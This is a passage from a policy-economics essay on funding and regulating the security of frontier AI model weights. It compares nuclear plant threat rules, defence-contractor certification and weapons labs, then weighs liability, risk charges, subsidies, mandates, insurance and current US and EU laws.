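A lab could cite the case to argue that defence against China is the government's job, but the case supports this less than it first appears to. The judges also noted that Congress wanted nuclear materials in private hands to be secure against loss or diversion, and stealing a model is more like taking such material than like bombing a reactor.

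### The design basis threat

Reactor owners must still defend their plants against a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, defines this threat by specifying how many attackers a plant must be able to resist, and with what weapons and tactics. The owner hires the guards and builds the barriers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the National Guard and Coast Guard may provide limited help, but the private force is responsible for the plant.

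The threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against has grown more severe over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the first version in the late 1970s and added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and an intruder driving into a nuclear site, both in 1993. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers with better weapons. Congress told it in 2005 to revise the rule again, and the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) added attacks by boat, simultaneous attacks by several groups, and cyberattacks.

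The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2007 rule defines attackers by their capabilities, regardless of who sponsors them. It covers attackers up to the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to resist. Any stronger force is outside the rule, whether or not it comes from an enemy state. The NRC can raise the standard if private forces gain better defences.

Attacks from the air are the main exception. The NRC left it to the military and other agencies to prevent them, and rejected a proposal to surround plants with steel beams and cables. But since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, new reactor designs have had to ensure that an airliner crash would not cause a major release of radiation. Existing plants must have plans for keeping the fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Owners therefore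 pay to limit the damage from some attacks they have no duty to prevent.

### What it cost, and who drew the line

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, cites an industry estimate that security improvements since September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the country's 65 sites. By 2010 the total was $2 billion, according to Walters, who worked for the industry's trade association. The $2 billion equals about 11 days of Anthropic's recent revenue, before adjusting for inflation. Walters also wrote that the industry had added some 5,000 security officers, but the Congressional Research Service later reported that the entire force was only somewhat larger than 5,000, so the increase was probably smaller.

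Many plants belonged to utilities that could pass these costs on to customers, because state regulators let them recover reasonable expenses through electricity prices. A lab has no such regulator, and it may lose customers if it raises its prices to pay for security while its rivals spend less.

The NRC says it does not base the threat on cost, and a 1987 court decision bars it from weighing cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. Still, the word "reasonably" allows cost to influence the decision. The trade association told the commission that defending against one proposed weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also argued that such weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, so the government should deal with them. The NRC's staff dropped several weapons from its draft, and the commissioners removed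 two more.

NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed the draft because of further analysis, not because of the industry's objections. GAO did not claim otherwise, but thought the process created the appearance of industry influence. It recommended that the commission write down its criteria for what a private force can reasonably resist. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in court that the definition of the threat should not depend at all on what private guards can handle, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

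Regulators can also weaken the standard. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed more flexible rules on security, drug testing and staff fatigue, which it expects to save the industry and itself about $45 million to $52 million a year. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the proposal is clearly meant to save owners money and would make attacks easier. The savings are roughly half a million dollars per reactor a year, so even a small increase in the chance of a serious radioactive release could outweigh them.

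The NRC opposed having the government take over the guarding entirely. It estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year. It also worried that guards who answered to the government and operators who answered to the company would get in each other's way during an emergency. Its 1976 study had concluded that federal guards would be no more effective than well-trained private ones.

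### Contractors that hold government secrets

The government pays more directly when it is the customer. A company that works with classified information must join the National Industrial Security Program. *The National Industrial Security Program*, an official brochure archived in 2009, describes the main steps: the government clears the staff, checks that the facility is eligible, and makes sure the company has security systems to protect the information. About 800,000 people in industry held clearances at the time.

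Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. Security spending usually counts as overhead, which the company spreads across all its work. If a contractor does 80% of its business under such contracts and spends $10 million on security, the government pays $8 million. Ancitus, a firm that sells compliance services, calls this a longer-lasting source of funding than grants, because the contractor can recover the cost every year.

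The US government also pays to protect its own secrets. It spent more than $18.3 billion on security classification in fiscal year 2017, and contractors spent another $1.5 billion, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). Taxpayers probably paid for much of the contractors' spending too, through contract prices.

Recovering security costs through government contracts works poorly for a company that sells mainly to private customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose the illustrative lab had Anthropic's current revenue and earned $100 million a year from cost-reimbursed government work. That work would bring in about 0.15% of its revenue, so the government would pay about the same share of its $347 million security budget, or $0.5 million.

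### The dispute over CMMC

Most defence contractors never see classified documents, but many handle sensitive information such as technical drawings. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that they protect it. The first phase relies largely on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, the second phase would have required many contractors to have a certificate from an outside assessor.

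The Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme on 13 July and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026). The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) welcomed the decision and said the programme imposed costly burdens on small contractors. It had estimated the cost for a small firm at about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

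In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment of a small firm would cost about $105,000. The estimate left out the cost of the security controls because contracts had required most of them since 2017. Much of the dispute is therefore about which costs to count. Certification would cost far more for a company that had ignored the earlier requirement than for one that had complied. A regulator of AI labs would also have to decide which costs count as new.

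Contractors with fixed-price contracts receive only the price they bid, so they can recover compliance costs only by bidding higher. Ancitus quotes the objection that adding $100,000 of these costs to a competitive bid means losing it. The firm expected this disadvantage to disappear within two years, once every bidder had the same costs. The suspension makes that less likely, since companies that paid for compliance early now compete with companies that waited. Redstone GCI's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II and Seeks Input* (2026) advises fixed-price contractors to consider asking for a price adjustment if the suspension affects them significantly.

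The Pentagon has since concentrated on reducing the burden. Five of the seven questions it put to industry were about cost and paperwork, according to Secureframe (2026), which sells compliance software. Small contractors can also get free training and tools through Project Spectrum, a government programme (SmallGovCon, *GAO Evaluation of CMMC Program and Important Information for Defense Contractors*).

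MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most respondents had a certificate or were still working towards one, and had largely left their security spending unchanged. Redspin sells assessments, and companies that answer such surveys may care more about security than most.

The main objection to CMMC, its cost, barely applies to frontier labs. Anthropic earns the $593,800 in less than five minutes. But the competitive problem does apply, because a lab that pays for strong security before its rivals have to may lose business to them.

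### Government weapons laboratories

At laboratories such as Los Alamos, the government owns the site and the secrets, contractors manage the work, and taxpayers pay for the security. In the early 2020s, Congress gave the agency responsible for nuclear weapons between about $800 million and $1 billion a year for physical security.

The Department of Energy, which oversees these sites, sets its own design basis threats. GAO found that these threats included weapons the NRC had left out for power plants, and that the strictest standard applied to sites holding nuclear weapons or material for making them. The department reasoned that the theft or detonation of a weapon would be far worse than sabotage at a reactor. Cost still matters to the government, but the government does not have to consider what a private company can reasonably afford.

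Public ownership does not guarantee good security. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its weapons-grade uranium.

### What carries over to AI labs

| | Power reactor | Defence contractor | Weapons laboratory | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main customer | Electricity users | Often the government | Government | Private customers |
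| Who pays for routine security | Owner, often through electricity prices | Often the government, through contract prices | Taxpayers | Owner |
| Would a successful attack be obvious? | Usually | Not if spies copied files | Not if spies copied files | Not if spies copied the weights |
| Might the government want the asset? | Rarely | It often owns the secrets already | It owns them | Yes |

Defining attackers by their abilities would work well for labs, because a lab often cannot tell whether an intruder works for a government, especially now that criminals use similar techniques. If the law exempted labs from defending against states, a lab that lost its weights would have an incentive to blame a state. A regulator could instead require protection up to SL3 or SL4, whoever the attacker is, and raise the requirement as defences improve. At SL4, the lab itself would pay for some defence against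 governments.

The NRC also tests plants against its standard by having a trained team stage mock attacks on each one at least once every three years. It carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012, and in one exercise the attackers simulated damaging or destroying a complete set of vital equipment. The US government could similarly use its own hackers to test AI labs. The results would be more informative than an outside rating, especially if the testers had access to the lab's internal systems.

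Emergency help is less useful for labs than for reactors. The NRC counts on police and federal forces to respond if attackers overwhelm the guards. A thief may need only hours to copy a model's weights, and the lab may not notice. Most of the government's help would therefore have to come before an attack.

Frontier labs are also much richer than the utilities of 1967, so it is harder to argue that they cannot afford to defend themselves, and a regulator could reasonably expect more of them. But money may not be enough to reach SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited that judgement in connection with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

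Governments have several capabilities that a lab cannot easily buy. Their intelligence agencies can learn which labs a foreign intelligence service is targeting and how, and can check an employee's foreign contacts more thoroughly than a private employer can. Governments can also threaten to retaliate, which might deter a state that the lab's own defences could not stop.

Research is another good use of public money. Ladish says that, according to RAND, some of the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years. If the government paid to design tamper-resistant chips or secure data centres, every lab could use the designs, and none would have to fund work that also helped its rivals.

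### What the government has offered so far

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials to work with leading developers on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. Congress suggested that the Pentagon build on existing schemes such as CMMC.

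In 2026 another executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of certain frontier models, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published advice on stopping distillation.

These measures mostly offer cooperation and advice, not money, and the Pentagon's standards would matter only to labs that want to sell to it. Voluntary cooperation with the government can help a lab that already wants better security, but it does little to persuade one that has decided to spend less.

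Some former officials want to go further. Neuberger thinks the government should require the labs to do more, and Rosen told the *Financial Times* that people had been "warning about this for years", according to Faisal. Both have seen how governments handle foreign espionage, although people with that background may underestimate what strict security costs a company racing its competitors. A requirement would not settle who pays, since the government could impose a standard and still contribute to the cost.

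### Public money and its price

Public funding for security would subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, and few taxpayers would want to pay for security at a company with as much cash as Anthropic. A lab that can afford enough security may still buy too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A government can correct this with either a requirement or a subsidy, and a requirement costs taxpayers much less.

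The case for public funding is strongest when the government wants more protection than it could reasonably require of a lab, such as defence against a top-priority operation by a rival state. It is weakest for ordinary measures, such as hardware keys, that the lab would have bought anyway, because the money then only makes the lab's owners richer.

In return for funding a lab's security, the government could ask for a stake in the company. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already promised. A similar deal with a lab would answer part of the fairness objection but give the government a financial interest in a company it also has to regulate.

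Help in kind, such as a warning about a foreign spy, is harder to misuse than cash because a lab cannot pay it out as dividends. A lab could still respond by cutting its own security budget, so the government might offer such help only to labs that already meet a minimum standard.

State help can also bring state control. This risk is greater for AI labs than it was for nuclear utilities, because the government may well want a lab's models but had little reason to want a utility's reactor. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. A lab that relied on the government to protect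 its weights would find it harder to refuse future demands, although neither of these disputes was about subsidies for security.

Security clearances are another example. They would shut out many foreign researchers and create new secrets to steal. Applicants have to disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a spy would want to know before approaching an engineer at a lab. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office.

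Ladish nevertheless favours a partnership between government and industry to reach SL5. Such a partnership would be safer if the officials who helped protect the weights could not copy or use them. They could, for example, test a lab's defences without receiving the files. Anthropic recommends that controls on the most capable models restrict even a company's chief executive. Those controls should apply equally to any official given access.

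## Policies that make developers bear the cost

A government that helps defend a lab against foreign spies still needs the lab to protect itself. The government can make theft more expensive for the lab, make security cheaper, or require a given level of protection for the lab's models. Making the lab pay for the harm a theft does to others would internalise that external loss, meaning the loss would fall on whoever controls the risk.

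The next table shows what several policies would achieve in the illustrative example if they worked perfectly. The lab's cost includes its security spending, its own expected loss and any payments to victims or the government.

| Policy (illustrative, per year) | Security spending | Chance of theft | Lab's cost | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $347 million | 4.5% | $794 million | $0 |
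| Lab pays a quarter of external losses | $706 million | 2.5% | $1,512 million | $0 |
| Charge equal to the expected external loss | $1,314 million | 1.4% | $2,728 million | Receives $1,273 million |
| 90% subsidy | $1,314 million | 1.4% | $273 million | Pays $1,183 million |
| Order to spend $1,314 million | $1,314 million | 1.4% | $1,456 million | $0 |

The full charge, the subsidy and the order all produce the same security, but the lab's yearly cost under the charge is ten times its cost under the subsidy. Making the lab pay only a quarter of external losses would still remove 78% of the $2.1 billion that society wastes each year when the lab chooses its own level of security, because the first extra dollars of security prevent the most harm.

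### Liability

A court applying negligence law has to decide how much care was enough. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Raising the illustrative lab's security budget from $347 million to $1,314 million would cost $967 million a year and prevent about $3.1 billion of expected total loss, so the lab would fail the test if it kept the lower budget.

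To apply the negligence test, a court must know what each security measure costs and how much risk it removes, and would have to work this out years later from the testimony of opposing experts. A lab that passes the test also owes nothing for the remaining $1,273 million of expected yearly harm, so negligence law gives it no reason to train fewer dangerous models.

Strict liability makes the lab pay however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to judge its security budget, and the lab has to take the remaining harm into account. But victims still have to prove that the stolen model caused their injuries. If they could do so one time in four, and the lab could always pay in full, it would bear a quarter of external losses and spend $706 million on security. If it had only $131 billion to lose, it would spend $354 million, because it couldn't pay in full for the catastrophes that make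 up the external loss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a partial solution in 2024. When a developer causes an accident small enough for it to pay for, but the same conduct could have caused uninsurable harm, courts would add punitive damages to account for that risk. Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The developer would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened.

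The proposal depends on smaller cases, and the illustrative example has none, because 991 thefts in 1,000 harm nobody outside the lab. Suppose another one theft in 20 led to a minor attack. Courts would have to award about $1.8 trillion after each minor attack to make the lab bear the full $90 billion average. A lab with $131 billion could not pay that, but it would lose everything after about 6% of thefts instead of 0.9%. Its best security budget would be about $495 million, compared with $373 million under ordinary strict liability.

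US courts would probably resist such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor attack did $100 million of damage, $1.8 trillion would be 18,000 times the compensation. Victims would still have to prove causation.

### Charging for the risk

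A government could instead charge the lab for the risk of theft before any theft happens. Arthur Pigou, a British economist, proposed in 1920 that governments tax activities in proportion to the harm they do to others. In the illustrative example, the right charge is $900 million a year for each percentage point of the yearly chance of theft. The lab would then spend $1,314 million on security, the point beyond which reducing the risk further would cost more than it saved in charges and the lab's own losses.

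The lab pays the charge every year out of revenue, so its limited assets matter much less than they do under liability. The charge also doesn't require anyone to prove which model caused an attack. At the social optimum, it is $1,273 million a year, about a week of Anthropic's recent revenue.

To set the tax, the regulator must estimate the external loss from a theft and the lab's chance of suffering one, but it does not need to know what security costs the lab. It cannot observe the chance of theft, so it would probably score the lab's visible controls, and the lab would buy whatever earned the best score. A simpler tax on revenue or computing power would avoid this measurement problem but would not reward security, since a careful lab would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

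No government appears to charge AI labs according to their risk of theft, but banking offers a precedent. Since 1993 the US agency that insures bank deposits has charged riskier banks higher premiums. From 1996 to 2006, however, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because the law stopped the agency from charging well-rated banks once its fund was large enough.

### When an order works better than a charge

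Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, also studied whether a regulator should set a price or a quantity. In a 1974 paper, he assumed that the regulator must decide before it knows how much compliance will cost. Applied to security, the price is a payment or charge per unit of protection, and the quantity is an order to provide a certain amount of protection. Let *c* be how steeply the cost of each further unit rises, *b* how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of a further unit. The advantage of a price over an order is then

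σ²·(c − b) / (2c²)

A price is better than an order when *c* is larger than *b*. If security turns out to be expensive, a lab facing a price buys less of it, which is sensible as long as the lost protection isn't worth much more than the money saved. When *b* is larger, an order is better because a small shortfall in security does a lot of damage.

Uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about cost. Doubts about the illustrative $90 billion are therefore no reason to prefer either approach, since an error in that figure would distort the price and the order equally.

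Uniform orders work badly when labs differ. Suppose a second lab faces the same risks as the illustrative lab, but halving its risk the first time costs $500 million instead of $100 million.

| Rule for the second lab (illustrative) | Security spending | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on its risk of theft | $2,662 million | $5,825 million |
| Order to spend $1,314 million | $1,314 million | $6,826 million |
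| Order to reach a 1.4% chance of theft | $6,571 million | $7,985 million |

The charge leads this lab to the right budget even if the regulator knows nothing about its costs. The order to reach a 1.4% chance wastes more than $2 billion a year, though it sounds the fairest because both labs end up equally safe.

The case for ordering a lab to reach a set level of security, rather than paying it to improve, is much stronger near a deterrence threshold. Suppose a foreign state will steal a model if breaking in costs less than $10 billion, and will otherwise give up. A regulator could pay the lab for each dollar that its defences add to the cost of a break-in, setting the rate so that, on its estimate of the lab's costs, the lab will stop at exactly $10 billion. If security proves 10% more expensive than the regulator expected, and the cost of each further unit of protection rises in proportion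 to the protection already in place, the lab will stop at about $9.1 billion and the state will steal the model. An order to reach $10 billion would have cost the lab about $1 billion more and prevented the theft.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell pointed out in 2002 that a charge can vary from unit to unit. If the lab's charge depended on its actual risk of theft, the charge would fall sharply at the threshold, giving the lab a strong incentive to reach it. In the smoother contest described earlier, the lab would pay for full deterrence once it bore $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, so even a charge far below the full loss would be enough.

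The choice therefore depends partly on who knows where the threshold is. An intelligence agency probably knows more than a lab about what a rival state would spend, while the lab knows more about its own network. This favours a rule like the one for nuclear plants, in which the government specifies which attackers a plant must be able to stop and the owner chooses how to stop them.

### Fines large enough to matter

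An order works only if ignoring it costs more than obeying it. The illustrative lab would be $661 million a year worse off if it spent $1,314 million instead of $347 million. A House draft from June 2026 would have made developers liable for up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements, Roll Call reported. That is at most $365 million a year, so a lab that treated the fine as just another cost would pay it rather than spend the $1,314 million. Facing that fine, the lab would obey an order to spend up to about $970 million, but no more.

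Few managers would openly break the law for years to save money, and a regulator might have other powers, such as suspending sales. But regulators miss some violations. If they caught the lab only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion a year.

Standards can also become outdated. A rule that requires particular controls may stay in force after attackers have learned to get around them, and a lab that passes every inspection may stop looking for other weaknesses. A rule that instead specifies which attackers a lab must be able to stop avoids these problems, but compliance is easier to dispute.

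### Disclosure and audit

A disclosure rule makes a lab publish its security plans or report its failures, and leaves customers, investors and officials to react. The government needs to know much less to use such a rule than to use a charge or an order. If compulsory reporting added $5 billion to the illustrative lab's own loss from a theft, through investigations and lost customers, its best security budget would rise from $347 million to $448 million.

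The same rule could discourage a lab from looking for thefts, because it cannot report a theft it has not noticed. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a requirement to monitor the systems that hold the weights.

Plans can be too vague to be useful. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that reviews AI companies' safety policies, criticized OpenAI's security standard for not specifying which attackers it was meant to stop, and Google DeepMind for describing its own security levels as recommendations. A law that punishes labs for breaking their published promises may encourage more vagueness, because vague promises are harder to break.

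Audits address part of the problem, and they could also reassure rivals, who cannot check a lab's security themselves, as AI Lab Watch notes. But auditors want repeat business from the companies they inspect, and a lab could choose the most lenient auditor. A government can reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. Spies would also have reason to recruit auditors with deep access.

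### Subsidies and the lowest tier

Suppose the government pays a share *s* of each dollar of security spending. The lab then minimises

(1 − s)·z + S(z, v)·L_P

which leads to the same choice as if it paid for everything but its own loss were L_P/(1 − s). To reach the social optimum, this must equal the total loss, L_P + L_E, so the government's share has to be

s = L_E / (L_P + L_E)

In the illustrative example, the subsidy rate is 90%, the external share of the total loss. To set the rate, the government needs to know only this share, not how security reduces risk. It could cut its bill from $1,183 million to $870 million by subsidising only spending above the $347 million that the lab would choose anyway.

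A subsidy this large would tempt a lab to relabel other spending as security. A new $100 million computer system would cost the lab only $10 million if an official classified it as security. The lab would also have an incentive to claim it would have spent very little without the subsidy.

Subsidies for a low level of security can also discourage companies from going further, as Kanai and Matsuura found for Japan's planned star ratings. Three stars require only a self-declaration, but four require an outside certificate. In their example, a company with a potential loss of one million (no currency is given) can get three stars for 60,000 or four for 75,000. If the market had fully adopted the ratings, three stars would give the company access to 100 transactions and four stars to 120, with a profit of 1,000 on each transaction.

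In Kanai and Matsuura's simulation, companies first seek three stars when about 11% of the market has adopted the ratings, because they would otherwise lose customers. They move up to four stars at about 66%, to win more business. When Kanai and Matsuura reduced the cost of three stars to 50,000, companies never moved up to four.

| Support for three stars | Adoption needed before four stars pay |
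|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Cost reduced by 10,000 | 103%, so never |
| Cost reduced by 10,000, and four stars bring 125 transactions instead of 120 | 82% |
| A grant of 10,000 that companies keep if they move up | 66% |

The trap occurs in this model, but the example only just produces it, and it disappears if companies keep their support when they move up. Kanai and Matsuura also warn that their simulation treats cheaper entry as weaker security, whereas an actual subsidy would reduce the company's bill without lowering the requirement. They therefore think real subsidies would increase investment by more than their results suggest. The scheme has not started, so they have no data from it.

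One recommended remedy is to create business that only companies with higher ratings can win. A legal mandate may not be enough, since companies may all settle at the minimum it requires. Similarly, a government that paid labs to reach SL3 could leave them with less reason to pay for SL4. Reserving public contracts for labs at SL4 would help only if the contracts were much larger than those of 2025.

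### Compulsory insurance

A government can require a lab to insure its liability to others, as most countries do for drivers. This would guarantee victims some compensation even if the lab went bankrupt, but insurers would struggle to judge a lab's security or to cover a catastrophe.

The effect of mandatory insurance depends heavily on the amount of cover required. A $1 billion requirement could make a small start-up much more careful, but a lab with $131 billion can already pay far more than that. For the largest labs, a modest requirement would mainly add inspections by the insurer. Neither the European Union nor California requires frontier developers to buy such insurance.

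### What the law requires now

The laws that specifically mention the security of frontier models rely mostly on disclosure and loosely worded standards.

| Law | Security duty | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Five days for stolen weights, under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
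| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | 15 days, but stolen weights count only if somebody is hurt or killed | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can impose fines from August 2026. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's current revenue would be about $2 billion. That would be enough to make the illustrative lab spend $1,314 million if it expected regulators to catch at least a third of violations.

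A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. A company that signs it must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then meet that goal with controls such as keeping a register of everywhere it stores the weights, encrypting them and limiting who can access them. The code does not require protection against the most capable states. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

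California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its framework requirement covers those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law lets each developer decide how strong its security should be and penalizes developers that don't follow their own plans. Its reporting rule has a serious gap, because the law would not require a developer to report that a spy agency had quietly copied its model if nobody was hurt.

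The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, a bill distinguished mainly by its requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Federal action has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls mainly concern what the models can do and whether the models break into other systems, not how well the company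 protects its weights.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would replace this voluntary approach. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, a day after an executive order on AI security (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act the same week. Besides the daily fines, it would have required large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and to hire a licensed auditor to check their compliance twice a year. The draft also covered many other subjects, including workforce development and AI literacy (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

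In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license auditors and have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

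Critics who broadly want regulation have found weaknesses in the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that it would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that it dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protection. Without it, an employee could report a concealed theft to the Under Secretary but might lose their job for doing so. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the office that would have to implement nearly all of the bill. That matters for security because how well a minimum requirement works depends on the officials who write it and check compliance.

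Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court. Blocking releases would not by itself prevent theft, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. The duty of care might help more if courts decided that it included guarding the weights.

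A more modest Senate bill would have the National Security Agency write security guidance for AI developers. Senator Todd Young introduced it in November 2025, and congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) shows no later progress.

### What Anthropic proposes

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments that covers security in more detail than most of these bills. Covered developers would have to protect their weights, training systems and internal processes against both outsiders and insiders, with protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise". In economic terms, a lab would have to consider the total loss from a compromise instead of only its own.

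The framework would also require regular mock attacks on developers' weights, training systems and algorithmic secrets. Developers would have to tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days and set up channels for sharing information about distillation. Outside evaluators with access to less restricted models would need strong security too.

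Anthropic's proposal is weak on enforcement. It recommends civil penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, but the violations it lists are failing to run evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. It does not list weak security or specify a security level such as SL4, so a lab could publish an accurate description of mediocre defences and avoid those penalties. However, Anthropic also says that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, so victims could still argue that the lab should have done more.

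At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Some of these could help protect weights, although weight protection is not one of the five. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could see whether the lab follows its security rules. If a speed limit slowed every leading lab equally, a lab could use the time to improve its security without falling behind.

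### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who would benefit most from the rules. Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

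The suspicion has a sound economic basis. If complying with a rule cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. An established company could gain from such a rule despite its cost, because fewer rivals could afford to compete.

The strength of the objection depends on which developers the rule covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, arguing that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually include most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's June framework uses the same threshold but exempts small start-ups, because it covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A threshold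 based on what a model can do would fit the economics better still, since a model no more dangerous than a freely available one needs little protection for other people's sake.

Distrust of Anthropic can also lead people to favor stricter rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. On this view, the government should write the stricter rules with less help from the labs. Anthropic's interest in a rule is a good reason to check its details, but it does not show that the rule would fail to reduce theft.

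### Combining the instruments

Shavell argued in 1984 that liability and regulation work well together because each makes up for some of the other's failures. A regulator can require precautions from a company that could never pay for a disaster, while the threat of lawsuits discourages carelessness the regulator did not anticipate. This works only if meeting the regulatory minimum does not protect a company from every claim, since a lab would otherwise have no legal reason to fix a weakness the rules did not mention.

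Combining liability with a subsidy can reduce the subsidy needed, but the saving depends on how much courts can collect. If the illustrative lab actually paid a quarter of external losses, a subsidy of 67.5% would be enough to reach the social optimum. If it had only $131 billion to lose, the government would still have to pay about 89% of the security budget.

Combining an order with a charge would be more useful. The order would set a minimum for every lab, based on the attackers the government most wants to stop, and the charge would encourage labs to exceed that minimum where they could do so cheaply. But the charge requires a reliable measure of risk, which does not exist yet. Audits should probably come first, because inspectors could start by checking basic controls and gradually learn which ones matter. Once audits were reliable, a regulator could require SL3, then SL4, with fines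 that grow with revenue.

Any public funding for protection beyond that minimum would have to start early. AI Lab Watch expects that preparing for SL5 in less than about two years would be prohibitively expensive, so a government that wants SL5 by 2029 would have to start paying for the work or ordering it in 2027.

A common requirement also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals have to accept the same delays. This works only if the requirement covers every lab with a model worth stealing. Stan writes that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all US companies, as having the most advanced models, so a single American law could cover all three.
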